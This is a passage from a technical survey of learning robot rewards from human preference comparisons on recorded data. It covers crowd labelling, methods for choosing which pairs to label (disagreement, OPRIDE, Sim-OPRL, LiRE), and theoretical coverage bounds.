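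Kim's team reports that labelling took at most ten minutes per dataset, except for the large mazes and the "medium-expert" locomotion data, which took one to two hours. Some of these times are hard to reconcile with the number of queries. A hundred answers in ten minutes allows six seconds each, and 1,000 answers for a large maze allows about four to seven seconds each, both of which are believable for three-second clips. But several datasets had 500 queries, and answering those in ten minutes would leave 1.2 seconds each, less than the length of a clip. The medium-expert datasets had only 100 queries but reportedly took at least an hour, which is 36 seconds or more per answer. Some of the figures may have been swapped, so about five seconds per answer seems a safer basis for planning.

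At that speed, even the crowd dataset would take fairly little time to label. It has about 62,000 queries, and the 15 million steps that Yuan's team mentions appear to be the steps inside all the clips. Without the 4,000 five-attribute queries, labelling would take about 80 hours at five seconds per query, or less than an hour per worker. The whole job certainly took longer, because it included writing and reading the instructions, checking the answers and replacing the bad ones. For the Atari games, labellers also had to play for at least ten minutes before they started.

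### Filtering the crowd's answers

Yuan's team checked the crd's labels in two ways while the answers were still coming in. The researchers had already answered a small set of queries themselves, and they discarded the labels if the crowd's accuracy on these queries fell below a threshold. They also looked through the labels, collected the common mistakes and improved the task description.

To test these measures, the team had experts label 300 segments from a simulated left turn at a junction. Crowd workers then labelled samples of 100 segments under three conditions: with only the task description, with five example answers and a detailed explanation added, and with the filters added as well. Agreement with the experts rose at each step and reached 98%.

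The 98% agreement is partly a result of the filter, since removing labels for disagreeing with experts almost automatically raises agreement with experts. The left turn also has some of the clearest rules in the dataset: finishing beats not finishing, avoiding a collision beats having one, and otherwise the faster car wins. Agreement on "walking abnormally" could well be lower. The experts also wrote the rules, so the figure measures how well the workers followed the instructions, not whether the instructions describe good driving.

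### Crowd labels against hand-written rewards

The more practical test is whether crowd labels produce good policies. Yuan's team trained reward models on them and compared the resulting policies with those learned from a scripted teacher's labels or directly from the hand-written reward. The averages below come from implicit Q-learning, a widely used offline reinforcement learning algorithm, with a simple neural network as the reward model. In the first three rows, 0 is the score of random behaviour and 100 that of an expert. The last row gives the percentage of successful drives.

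| Tasks | Hand-written reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Mazes | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Robotic hand | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| Driving | 70 | 63 | 71 |

With this algorithm, crowd labels did about as well as error-free scripted ones on locomotion and slightly worse on the mazes and the robotic hand. The hand-written reward has an advantage in the first three rows, because the benchmark computes the score from that same reward. Annotators who mark down a fast but stumbling walker are following their instructions, but a policy trained on their labels may score lower as a result.

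Driving allows a fairer comparison, because the measure is whether the car arrives. The hand-written reward had eight components, which the team says it revised repeatedly. Crowd labels matched its average success rate, but only because they did better on the left turn, with 70% against 53%. They did worse on the other two scenarios, with 62% against 71% and 80% against 85%.

The choice of learning algorithm can matter more than the choice of labeller. With another algorithm, TD3+BC, crowd labels averaged 51.9 on locomotion and scripted labels averaged 74.8. When the team replaced the simple reward network with a transformer like Kim's, crowd labels did better, averaging 71.8 to the scripted labels' 63.3. Each result averages only three training runs. The evidence supports the claim that untrained people can produce usable labels when given good instructions, but it is too unstable to show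 whether crowd or scripted labels are better in general.

### Human judgements of real robots

Everything so far concerns simulated robots. Human labels for real robots are much scarcer and tend to be collected for a single project, like those Torne's group gave to robot attempts between training runs.

In *How to Peel with a Knife*, one of the most detailed examples, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) taught a Kinova arm to peel cucumbers, apples and potatoes using 50 to 200 recorded trajectories. They first trained a policy to imitate human-controlled demonstrations, then improved it with a reward model fitted to human judgements of the recordings.

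These judgements are ratings, not comparisons. One expert scored every trajectory from 0 to 9 for the overall look of the peel, including its smoothness and continuity. The same expert split each trajectory into half-second pieces and put each into one of six thickness categories. A table converted the categories and scores into numbers, and the reward for each step was a weighted sum of the two.

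Thickness labelling is laborious. A cucumber demonstration, a single stroke of the knife, took 46 seconds on average and needed about 90 labels, so 50 demonstrations needed roughly 4,600. The detail seems to have helped. With rewards for every step, the improved policy succeeded in all five trials on apples and all five on potatoes. With one reward per trajectory, it succeeded in two of five on apples and none on potatoes. When the rewards for every step only distinguished good from bad, it failed every time.

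Both kinds of judgement were necessary. Before fine-tuning, the policy succeeded in 60% of apple trials. Fine-tuning on thickness alone lowered this to 40%, and on overall appearance alone to zero. With only five trials per condition, chance could strongly affect the results, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, but it is unlikely to explain differences as large as 100% against zero.

The team held back 20% of the trajectories to test the reward model. The model ranked more than 90% of pairs the same way as the human labels, and most of its larger errors were on cases that the expert also found ambiguous. Since the same person supplied the training and test labels, this shows that one person's standard was consistent enough to learn, but another cook might prefer a thicker peel. The team also had to set separate conversion tables and weights for each vegetable or fruit.

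Ratings can easily be turned into comparisons by pairing any two trajectories with different scores and labelling the higher-scoring one as preferred. A set of 200 rated trajectories could yield up to 19,900 pairs, although these contain no more human judgement than the 200 ratings. Liang's team converted ratings this way for Robometer, whose training data includes 12,379 videos from RoboArena, most of them failures. In RoboArena, people test general-purpose policies on real Franka arms and score how much of the task each attempt completed.

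### Comparisons without labellers

RoboArena supplies only about 1% of Robometer's training data. Liang and colleagues wanted a reward model that works across robots and tasks, and they note that human preference annotations of robot trajectories are limited. So they collected over a million existing videos from 21 kinds of robot, along with some of people, and wrote rules that build the comparisons automatically:

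1. **Success against failure.** The program takes two videos with the same instruction, such as "put the plate in the rack". If one is an expert demonstration and the other a failed attempt, it prefers the demonstration. If both have progress scores, it prefers the higher one.
2. **Right task against wrong task.** It takes two videos with different instructions and picks one of the instructions. The video that belongs to that instruction wins, however well the robot in the other video did its own task.
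3. **Forwards against rewound.** It takes a stretch of a successful video and makes a second version that runs forwards and then partly backwards, or backwards throughout. In the rewound version the plate rises out of the rack again, so the normal version wins.

The second rule trains the model to use the instruction. The third provides artificial failures for tasks with no recorded failures.

Robometer is a four-billion-parameter vision-language model, a network that takes in video and text together. It learns from the comparisons and also learns to estimate, for each frame, how far the task has progressed. It processes both videos together to predict which is better, whereas a Bradley-Terry reward model scores each clip separately. The team tested how well each version ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus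 the share in the wrong order. In unseen scenes, τ was 0.64 for the joint comparison and 0.33 for the Bradley-Terry version.

If there are no ties, Robometer's τ of 0.64 means that it puts 82% of pairs in the right order. RoboReward, the strongest competing model, reached 0.50, or 75%. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so part of its lead comes from its larger training set.

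Training on comparisons improved Robometer. A version that learned only to estimate progress reached 0.31. Adding comparisons built from successful videos raised this to 0.54, and adding real failures raised it to 0.64. Comparisons also make failed attempts easier to use. It is hard to say how far along a robot was when it dropped a plate, but easy to say that the attempt was worse than a success.

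Liang's team also tested the rewards in offline learning. They recorded a mixture of expert and clumsy demonstrations on an SO-101, a type of arm that wasn't in the training data, and trained policies for two tasks with implicit Q-learning. With Robometer's rewards, the average success rate was 2.4 times that of the better alternative for each task, either RoboReward or a simple reward for success. The team attributes the gain to informative rewards at every step, which reduce the need to trace a distant success back to early actions. Robometer's frame-by-frame progress estimates also depend on expert demonstrations, so the gain can't be attributed to the generated comparisons alone.

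### What generated comparisons leave out

None of the three rules can produce labels that train the model to prefer careful handling. Suppose one video shows an arm lowering a plate gently into the rack and another shows it dropping the plate in from five centimetres without breaking it. The first rule cannot rank them because both have the same instruction and count as complete. The second rule requires videos of different tasks, and the third would only pair each video with a rewound copy of itself.

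Worse, the first rule can penalise care, because a rough attempt that succeeds beats a slow, gentle one that runs out of time. In the peeling experiment, every score above 3 counted as a success, so rules like these would have treated a barely acceptable peel and an excellent one as equal, even though the expert's ratings were meant to capture that difference.

Liang and colleagues note that Robometer has no direct access to contact forces or to how firmly the robot grips an object, so it may miss a failure until the failure becomes visible. They also say that it was not trained to recognise dangerous states.

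A lab could instead ask a general vision-language model which clip looks more careful. Several projects already use such models as labellers. Liang's team describes two, RL-VLM-F and a later method by Venkataraman's group for offline learning on real robots, in which the model compares single frames from the videos. A single frame shows where the plate is but usually not how fast it got there, so comparing frames works better for judging progress than for judging care.

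Such labels can also be unreliable. SOAR, a collection of autonomous attempts by a small WidowX arm, came with success and failure labels from a vision-language model. Liang and colleagues found that many of these labels were wrong, and that some tasks were impossible in the scene or already under way in the first frame. They had a second vision-language model check the first, middle and last frames of each recording, and it rejected 45% of the collection. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, but a lab that uses one to judge how careful a robot was would still need some human answers to check it against.

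## Choosing which recorded pairs to label

A lab with 500 recordings of plate placements can form 124,750 pairs. Even at five seconds per answer, labelling every pair would take one person more than 170 hours, and cutting the recordings into clips multiplies the number of pairs. If a person is still available to answer questions, the lab has to choose which pairs to ask about.

The simplest approach is to draw pairs at random. Shin and colleagues instead choose them in a loop:

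1. Ask the person about a few random pairs and train several reward models on the answers.
2. Draw many candidate pairs from the recordings and score each by how useful its label is likely to be.
3. Show the person the highest-scoring pair, add the answer to the data, retrain the models and return to step 2.

Scoring a candidate pair takes little compute because it only requires running the reward models on stored data. The search can stop at any time and use the best pair found so far.

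### Disagreement and information gain

To score a pair, the learner needs some measure of what it doesn't know. Shin's group trained seven networks on the same labels, each from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree where the labels settle the matter and to differ elsewhere. If a fraction $p$ of them gives the first clip the higher total, the *disagreement* score is the variance of that vote:

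$$p(1-p)$$

If four models rate the first clip higher and three rate the second higher, the score is $\frac{4}{7} \times \frac{3}{7} \approx 0.245$, the highest possible with seven models. If all seven rate the same clip higher, the score is $1 \times 0 = 0$, so the learner won't select the pair for labelling while any other pair divides the models.

All seven models can agree and still be wrong, since they learned from the same few labels. If they all score a dropped plate above a lowered one, that pair gets a disagreement score of zero, and the person may never be asked to label it.

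Disagreement also ignores how confident each model is. *Information gain* takes this into account:

$$I(\theta; Y \mid \mathcal{D}) = H(Y \mid \mathcal{D}) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[H(Y \mid \theta, \mathcal{D})\right]$$

Here $Y$ is the person's answer, $\theta$ is the parameters of one reward model, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the data so far. $H$ is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the answer is, from 0 bits for a certainty to 1 bit for a coin toss. The first term is the entropy of the models' average prediction, and the second is the average entropy of their separate predictions. The gain is large when the average prediction is close to a coin toss but each separate prediction is close to certain.

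Suppose four models give the first clip a 95% chance of winning and three give it 5%. The average is 56%, with an entropy of 0.99 bits, while each model's own entropy is 0.29 bits, so the information gain is 0.70 bits. If the four instead give it 51% and the three give it 49%, the gain is about 0.0003 bits. Both pairs have the same disagreement score, 0.245. The clips in the second pair are probably nearly equal, so a person would find them hard to tell apart.

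### Chosen pairs against random pairs

Shin's group tested the rules with a scripted teacher. In the small maze, where the robot is a ball that must reach a fixed target, the learner began with 5 random pairs and then chose 10 more, one at a time. The table gives results for the five tasks on which the group expected the reward to matter most. A score of 100 means the policy did as well as one trained on the true reward, and 0 means it did no better than random behaviour.

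| Task | Random pairs | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Larger maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Kitchen arm | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |

(The caption to the original results puts the small-maze scores at round five, which would mean 10 labels in total and not 15.)

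Choosing pairs by disagreement worked better than choosing them at random on four of the five tasks, and random choice did best on the fifth, the traffic task. The group also tried a way to measure uncertainty that needs less compute, using a single network with random parts switched off on each pass. With either selection rule, this method did worse than random choice on at least four of the five tasks.

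The lead in the mazes is fragile. Each score averages three training runs, and the group also reports an average that gives less weight to the best and worst runs. By that measure, choosing pairs by disagreement scores 96.2 against 89.5 for random pairs in the small maze, but only 91.4 against 90.6 in the larger one. One or two bad runs with random pairs may therefore account for much of the original gap.

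The results also depend on the policy algorithm. The scores in the table come from advantage-weighted regression, which imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those that turned out well. With conservative Q-learning, disagreement scored lower than random pairs in both mazes (54.8 against 87.0 and 33.1 against 41.1), while information gain scored higher than random pairs in both.

In the running task, selecting pairs by disagreement helped most when the learner started with 50 random labels. The group argues that 25 labels are too few to train models whose disagreement is informative, while 100 are enough to train a good reward model without further selection.

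### An orbit that nobody recorded

A policy trained from selected comparisons can also learn behaviour that no single recording contains. In the earlier anticlockwise example, no recorded journey includes a full circuit. One of the authors compared short clips and preferred those that moved anticlockwise. The reward model learned which direction was good at each place, and the policy learner joined pieces of different journeys into a continuous orbit.

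The same group trained a cart with a hinged pole from 1,000 recordings of random behaviour, each 200 steps long. The pole was balanced and in view for 23 steps of an average recording, compared with 111 steps under the learned policy. When the task was to spin the pole anticlockwise, the figure rose from 72 steps to 190.

In a pilot study, six people tried to teach both the orbit and a goal location in the larger maze. Retraining the reward models after every answer would have taken too long, so each person first labelled 100 random pairs, and the selection rule then picked 15 of these for training. All six succeeded in teaching the orbit. In the maze, training on the true reward scored 134.6 on the task's own scale. When all 600 answers were pooled, selecting by disagreement scored 122.6 and random selection 122.5. When each person's answers were used separately, random selection scored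 slightly higher on average, at 119.8 against 117.3.

Shin and colleagues plausibly suggest that 100 pairs are too few for selection to make much difference. The pilot is good evidence that people can teach a policy by labelling recorded pairs, but it provides no evidence that choosing which pairs to label helped them.

### Questions about behaviour that no good policy shows

The traffic task is puzzling because selection did improve the reward model there. After ten rounds, models trained on pairs chosen by disagreement ranked 88% of unseen pairs correctly, against 84% for random pairs. The other selection rules also beat random pairs on this measure, yet all of them led to a worse policy.

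The extra accuracy may have been in situations that a good policy would avoid. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) object in *OPRIDE* that rules like disagreement reduce uncertainty about the reward everywhere, including in those situations. In their example, two actions end the attempt at once, with rewards that could lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Two other actions have a known immediate reward of 0 but lead to states with high future reward. A rule that selects for uncertain rewards will compare the first two actions, although the best policy takes neither.

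Yang's group therefore asks about pairs that would help to identify the best policy. Their method, OPRIDE, trains several reward models on the answers so far and then uses offline reinforcement learning to compute a value function $V$ for each. It selects the two recorded clips, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, that maximise

$$\left| \left(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)\right) - \left(V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2)\right) \right|$$

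where $V_i$ and $V_j$ are two of the candidate value functions. (The experiments used only two.)

Suppose the first candidate gives a clip of slow lowering a value of 5 and a clip of letting go a value of 7, while the second gives them 5 and 1. The score is $|(5-5)-(7-1)| = 6$. The candidates rank the clips in opposite orders, so the person's answer will count against one of them. Now suppose the first candidate values two clips at 9 and 6, and the second values them at 4 and 1. The candidates differ by 5 on each clip, but both put the first clip ahead by 3, so the score is 0 and comparing the clips would not help distinguish the candidates.

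Using values instead of rewards answers much of the objection. The value of a state is defined assuming sensible actions from then on, so in Yang's example the starting state's value depends on the two promising actions, and the uncertain rewards of the other two have little effect on it.

With ten questions per task, OPRIDE's reported average on ten Meta-World tasks was 65.3, although its individual scores average 67.3. IDRL, an earlier method that also looks for questions relevant to the policy, averaged 57.0, and Shin's disagreement method averaged 30.4. The ten tasks don't seem to be a flattering selection, because OPRIDE also leads across all 24 tasks that Yang and colleagues report. Those averages work out at about 61 for OPRIDE, 53 for IDRL and 33 for disagreement.

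OPRIDE also adjusts how much later rewards count during policy learning, so its lead over the other methods isn't due to the questions alone. A separate test on seven tasks kept this adjustment and changed only the selection rule. The average score was about 58 with random pairs, 57 with disagreement and 83 with OPRIDE's rule. Two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping, accounted for about two-thirds of the gain over random pairs. On the full list of tasks, disagreement scored higher than OPRIDE at pulling a lever (63.2 against 51.8), and IDRL scored higher at basketball (82.7 against 61.4).

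A well-chosen question helps less as answers accumulate. On a hammering task, OPRIDE's score rose from 50 with ten questions to 76 with twenty and 79 with thirty, and another seventy questions added less than one point.

All of these robot results come from simulation. Yang's group recruited 15 people to answer questions chosen by OPRIDE, but those questions were about Atari games. Labellers may also find the method slow, because it retrains the value functions after every answer. A complete run of ten questions, including training the final policy, took about an hour on one graphics card.

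### Asking about simulated attempts

OPRIDE still has to pick its clips from the recordings, and these may contain few good attempts. Sim-OPRL, the method from *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, creates clips in a learned model of the environment instead. The practical version works as follows:

1. Train five models of the environment on the recordings and five reward models on the answers so far.
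2. For each reward model, train a policy inside the learned environment, with a penalty wherever the environment models disagree about what happens next.
3. Run these policies in the learned environment and show the person the two attempts whose comparison divides the reward models most.

Each simulated attempt shows what the robot would do if one of the reward models were right. A fumbled plate therefore appears mainly when some reward model scores fumbling highly, and then the person's answer is useful. The penalty keeps the policies away from situations the recordings barely cover, where the person would be judging attempts whose outcomes are largely guesswork. Performance fell when the researchers removed it.

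The next table shows how many labels each approach needed to come within 20 points of the best possible policy, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Recorded pairs, by disagreement | Simulated attempts | New attempts, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small toy problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room maze | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Running robot | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 | 75 |

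Sim-OPRL's label savings were very large on the toy problem and large on sepsis, but only about 30% on the running robot. A scripted teacher answered all the questions, so nobody had to watch a simulated clip. For a real arm that works from camera images, the learned model would have to produce video clear enough for a person to judge whether a plate landed gently.

The quality of the environment model also affects how many labels the method needs. Let $\epsilon$ be the loss in performance that the lab will accept, and $\epsilon_T$ the loss that would remain because of errors in the environment model even if the true reward were known. The number of labels then grows in proportion to

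$$\frac{1}{(\epsilon - \epsilon_T)^2}$$

If the lab accepts a loss of 20 points and the environment model accounts for 5 of them, the denominator is $15^2 = 225$. If the model accounts for 15, the denominator is $5^2 = 25$, and the lab needs nine times as many labels.

### Ranking clips to reuse each answer

A lab can also learn more from its questions by reusing clips across them. When the learner draws pairs independently, each answer usually compares two clips that never appear again. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) introduces LiRE, which builds a ranked list of clips using the same kind of question (better, worse or equal).

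To add a clip, the person compares it with one from the middle of the list. If the new clip is better, they next compare it with the middle of the upper half, and if it is worse, with the middle of the lower half. This continues until the clip has a place. If the person calls two clips equal, the new one joins the other's rank. Adding a clip to a list with seven ranks takes at most three comparisons.

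The finished list gives a label for every pair of clips in it. In Choi's Meta-World experiments, 100 questions ranked about 47 clips and produced roughly 1,100 labelled pairs. Sampling pairs independently would have covered 200 clips but produced only 100 labelled pairs. The list also gives some information about the strength of preferences, which single labels lack. If a gentle placement ranks above a clattering one, and the clattering one above a smashed plate, the gap between the first and the last must be larger than either gap between neighbours.

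With 500 answers from a scripted teacher, LiRE averaged a 75% success rate over eight tasks, compared with 40% for independent random pairs, 43% for Shin's disagreement method and 86% for training on the true reward. With 1,000 answers, the disagreement method averaged 43% and random pairs 44%, which is further evidence that choosing pairs by disagreement often adds little.

LiRE's lead also comes partly from dropping the exponentials in the Bradley-Terry formula, so that a clip's chance of being preferred is its share of the two clips' combined reward. On a box-closing task, the usual formula with independent pairs gave 10% success. Ranking alone raised this to 23% and the new formula alone to 11%, while the two together reached 52%.

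Choi and colleagues also tried human answers on a button-pressing task, with one of them giving 200 answers for each method. Ranking led to 91% success, against 43% for independent pairs with the same formula. A test with one task and one labeller, who also helped develop the method, can't establish much, but the difference is large.

Yang's group found that OPRIDE did better than LiRE on nine of ten tasks with ten questions per task. That number hardly suits LiRE, which can rank only about six clips with ten questions.

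Several people can't easily build one ranked list at the same time, because each question depends on the previous answer. A wrong answer early in the search can put a clip in the wrong half of the list and mislabel many pairs at once, although in Choi's tests LiRE handled random mistakes better than independent pairs did. The method also assumes that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will prefer A to C. Someone who cares about both gentleness and speed might break this rule by judging each pair on whichever quality differs more. Choi's group suggests building a separate list for each quality in future work.

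When Choi's group used disagreement to choose which clips to rank, results improved on two tasks but worsened on a third, possibly because the rule kept choosing similar clips that were hard to tell apart.

### Gaps that questions cannot fill

All of these methods depend on what the recordings contain. The anticlockwise orbit was possible because every part of it appeared in some recorded journey. If every recording of the plate-placing arm ends with a release from five centimetres, labels can show which of those releases people dislike least, but there is no clip of a plate being set down gently for people to compare them with. Sim-OPRL could simulate one, but its environment model would have no data on such placements.

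In the toy problem, Sim-OPRL generally needed fewer labels when the recorded behaviour was closer to ideal, but flawless recordings made learning from preferences hard because they lacked variety.

Yang and colleagues give a bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. One term in the bound shrinks as the person answers more questions. When the clips have to come from the recordings, the bound gains another term, which grows when the best policy often visits states that are rare in the data. More recordings reduce this term, but asking more questions does not.

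## Coverage: what a fixed dataset cannot reveal

The recordings in a fixed dataset have to show what the robot's actions lead to, and the labelled pairs have to show which outcomes people prefer. Researchers call both requirements *coverage*, but a dataset can meet either one without meeting the other.

Suppose the 500 recordings of plate placements include many in both the front and back rows of the rack, but every labelled pair shows only the front row. A robot can learn from the recordings how to reach either row, but the labels provide no evidence about whether people mind having plates at the back.

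Now suppose people compared clips from both rows and clearly preferred the back row, but every back-row clip begins with the arm already above that row. The learner can infer this preference from the comparisons, but it has to guess how to carry a plate past the front row without knocking something over, because no recording shows how.

Labels are usually scarcer than recordings. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *LEASE* that real-world preference datasets can hold fewer than a hundred labels, too few to cover all the states and actions that matter.

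### Coverage as a ratio

Theorists measure coverage by comparing two frequencies. Let $d^\pi_h(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and let $d^{\mathcal D}_h(s,a)$ be the same probability for the recordings. The per-step *concentrability coefficient* is the largest ratio between them:

$$C_{\text{step}}(\pi) = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d^\pi_h(s,a)}{d^{\mathcal D}_h(s,a)}$$

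If a careful policy always lowers the plate slowly from a certain state at step 30, and a quarter of the recordings show the same action there, the ratio is 4. The ratio is infinite if no recording shows that action there.

The same idea applies to a whole trajectory $\tau$:

$$C_{\text{traj}}(\pi) = \max_{\tau} \frac{d^\pi(\tau)}{d^{\mathcal D}(\tau)}$$

This second coefficient is never smaller than the first. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) explain in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that many trajectories pass through the same step, and all of them count towards its frequency.

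The whole-trajectory ratio can be far larger than the per-step ratio. Suppose that placing a plate involves ten two-way choices, such as gripping the left or right side of the rim, and that in the recordings each choice goes either way independently and with equal probability. The target policy always makes one particular set of ten choices. Each of those choices appears in about 250 of the 500 recordings, so the per-step ratio is $1/0.5 = 2$. But the full combination has a probability of $(1/2)^{10}$, so the whole-trajectory ratio is 1,024, and there is a 61% chance that none of the 500 recordings contains it.

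Both coefficients depend on which policy $\pi$ stands for. *One-policy coverage* means that the ratio is finite, and preferably small, for a single target, usually the best policy. *All-policy coverage* means that the ratio is small for every policy the learner could produce. A dataset that contains only careful placements can cover a careful policy very well while providing no coverage of a policy that throws plates. Robot datasets rarely have all-policy coverage, because collecting it would require recording destructive behaviour as well.

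One-policy coverage can be enough if the learner is pessimistic, since it then avoids policies that the data don't support. But the learner must also be pessimistic about the reward. Jia and colleagues analyse a procedure much like the standard pipeline, with a single reward model for all policies. Their guarantee requires all-policy coverage, whichever offline learning algorithm the lab uses, because the reward model could be wrong about the policy that the algorithm produces. They suggest choosing a separate reward model for each candidate policy to avoid this requirement.

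### A guarantee from one good policy

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first guarantee that needs only one-policy coverage and also allows flexible reward models, such as neural networks. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, works as follows:

1. Find the reward function that best explains the labels.
2. Keep every reward function that explains them almost as well. Call this set $\mathcal R$.
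3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function in the set.

In symbols, step 3 is

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \min_{r \in \mathcal R} \left( J(\pi; r) - \mathbb E_{\tau \sim \text{ref}}[r(\tau)] \right)$$

where $J(\pi; r)$ is the policy's expected total reward under $r$. The subtracted term is the average reward of some reference trajectories, usually the recordings. It is there because comparisons only determine differences in reward, so a policy's score has a meaning only relative to something else.

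With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy falls short of the target policy by at most a constant times

$$C_r\, \kappa \sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of labelled pairs and $\mathcal N$ measures how many meaningfully different reward functions the learner considers.

$C_r$ is a concentrability coefficient made for comparisons. Take a candidate reward function, and let $e$ be its error about the difference in reward between two trajectories. $C_r$ is the largest value, over all candidates, of

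$$\frac{\mathbb E_{\text{target, ref}}[e]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{labelled pairs}}[e^2]}}$$

or zero if that is negative. It is large when some reward function fits the labelled pairs well but is badly wrong about the target policy. With the recordings as the reference, $C_r^2$ is at most $C_{\text{traj}}$ and can be far smaller.

The factor $\kappa$ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve over the range of possible rewards. If total rewards run from 0 to 1, $\kappa$ is about 5, and if they run from 0 to 5, it is about 150. The number of labels needed grows with $\kappa^2$, so the wider range could require nearly 900 times as many. People prefer the higher-reward option 99.3% of the time when the difference is 5 and 99.8% of the time when it is 6, so telling those two differences apart takes a great many labels. This growth is a worst case, and a dataset with many close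 pairs may need far fewer labels.

The guarantee also implies that the learned policy should do at least as well as the reference recordings do on average, because $C_r$ is zero when the target is the behaviour in those recordings.

All of this assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model (or another known formula of the same kind), that the true reward is among the candidates, that rewards are bounded and that the pairs are independent draws. The basic theorem also assumes that the learner already knows what every action leads to. When it has to learn this from the recordings, the bound gains a second term:

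$$H\, r_{\max}\, C_P \sqrt{\frac{\log(H \mathcal N_P/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, $\mathcal N_P$ measures the variety of environment models being considered, and $C_P$ measures how well the recordings cover the target policy's steps.

The two terms correspond to the two kinds of coverage, and the second term needs only per-step coverage. In the example with ten choices, the learner has seen every part of a new combination, so it can predict what the combination would do, but not necessarily how much people would like it.

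### Why whole-trajectory judgements can demand so much

Zhan and colleagues also proved that this difficulty is real. If the reward can be any function of the whole trajectory, then for large $N$ no algorithm can guarantee an error much smaller than

$$\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{traj}} - 1}{N}}$$

so the number of labels has to grow roughly in proportion to the whole-trajectory coefficient. A person might like the tenth choice only after one particular combination of the other nine, and judgements of the other 1,023 combinations would not reveal this.

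A second lower bound is more surprising. Even when the reward is a plain sum over steps, good per-step coverage may not be enough. The proof uses a case with two choices that matter, which could be the speed of the approach and the speed of the release:

| Approach, then release | Share of recordings | Total reward if people like slowness | Total reward if people like speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, fast | Half | 1 | 1 |
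| Fast, slow | Half | 1 | 1 |
| Slow, slow | None | 2 | 0 |
| Fast, fast | None | 0 | 2 |

Each choice appears in half of the recordings, so the per-step ratio is 2. But both kinds of recording earn 1 point whichever taste people have, so the labels are random, and even a million of them would not help. A learner that picks "slow, slow" gets either everything right or everything wrong. Any learner loses 1 point out of 2 on average over the two possibilities.

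### What additive rewards can save

This example only works because a slow approach always comes with a fast release. If the two choices were independent, a quarter of the recordings would be slow throughout and a quarter fast throughout, and comparing those would quickly answer the question.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, make an assumption that rules out such cases. All their recordings come from one policy that chooses actions from the current state alone. (If the state included the speed of the approach, this policy could still pair slow approaches with fast releases. But then no recording would show a slow release in the state that follows a slow approach, and the per-step ratio would be infinite.) They also assume that the reward adds up over steps, and that the learner's reward and value functions are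 flexible enough. The learned policy's shortfall is then roughly proportional to

$$H^2 \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{step}}(\pi^*)}{N}}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. So per-step coverage of one good policy is enough for learning from comparisons. The full bound also contains constants that depend on the comparison model, which may well be large for the same reason as $\kappa$. Jia and colleagues had already replaced whole-trajectory coverage with per-step coverage a year earlier, both for total scores and for preferences.

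In the example with ten choices, $C_r^2$ is about 512 if the reward can be any function of the trajectory, but 5 if it is a sum of ten separate rewards, one for each choice. The number of labels in Zhan's bound is proportional to $C_r^2$, so assuming an additive reward reduces that number about a hundredfold. The set of candidate reward functions is also smaller, which reduces it further. Fewer labels are needed because each comparison now provides evidence about several of the ten rewards at once, and therefore about combinations of choices that nobody recorded.

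Whole-trajectory labels can still require more data than per-step rewards. For numerical scores, Ren and Xie show that reaching an error of $\epsilon$ can take on the order of $H^4/\epsilon^2$ scored trajectories, compared with a known lower bound of $H^3/\epsilon^2$ when every step has its own reward. For a recording of 100 steps, the two differ by a factor of 100. Poor coverage doesn't explain this gap, because their hard case has a per-step ratio of at most 2 and completely predictable transitions.

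Two of the assumptions are questionable in robotics. First, many datasets pool recordings from several operators or policies. If one operator approaches slowly and releases fast while another does the opposite, the dataset matches the hard case in the table.

Second, people's judgements may not add up over steps. One smashed plate can ruin an attempt even if the rest went well. Ren and Xie study an extreme case where an attempt succeeds only if every step does, and each recording is labelled only with that overall result. Any learner may then need on the order of $2^H$ recordings for attempts of $H$ steps, even with good per-step coverage. If only one combination of choices works, nearly every recording is a failure, and each failure rules out very little. With 20 two-way choices, their bound requires about 260,000 recordings to get the expected loss below one-eighth. They also describe milder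 ways of combining steps that require a manageable number of recordings.

Other results weaken the coverage requirement by changing the question or the measure. Zhan and colleagues analyse labels that compare two actions in the same state, much like the takeovers in OHP-RL. The recordings then need to include the states that the best policy visits, and the compared actions need to include its choices and a range of alternatives, but the data need not cover whole trajectories. The factor $\kappa$ also tends to be smaller, because two actions in one state usually differ less in value than two complete attempts. But the labeller has to judge each action by how well things could go if the robot acted perfectly from then on, which is hard to do from a clip. The theorem also assumes that the best action is rarely almost tied with another.

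Yang and colleagues analyse OPRIDE using a coefficient that compares the errors of candidate value functions on the target policy's steps with their errors on the recorded steps. This coefficient is never larger than the plain per-step ratio. For example, if no candidate value function depends on a plate's colour, recordings of white plates also cover blue ones.

### Groups that nobody compared

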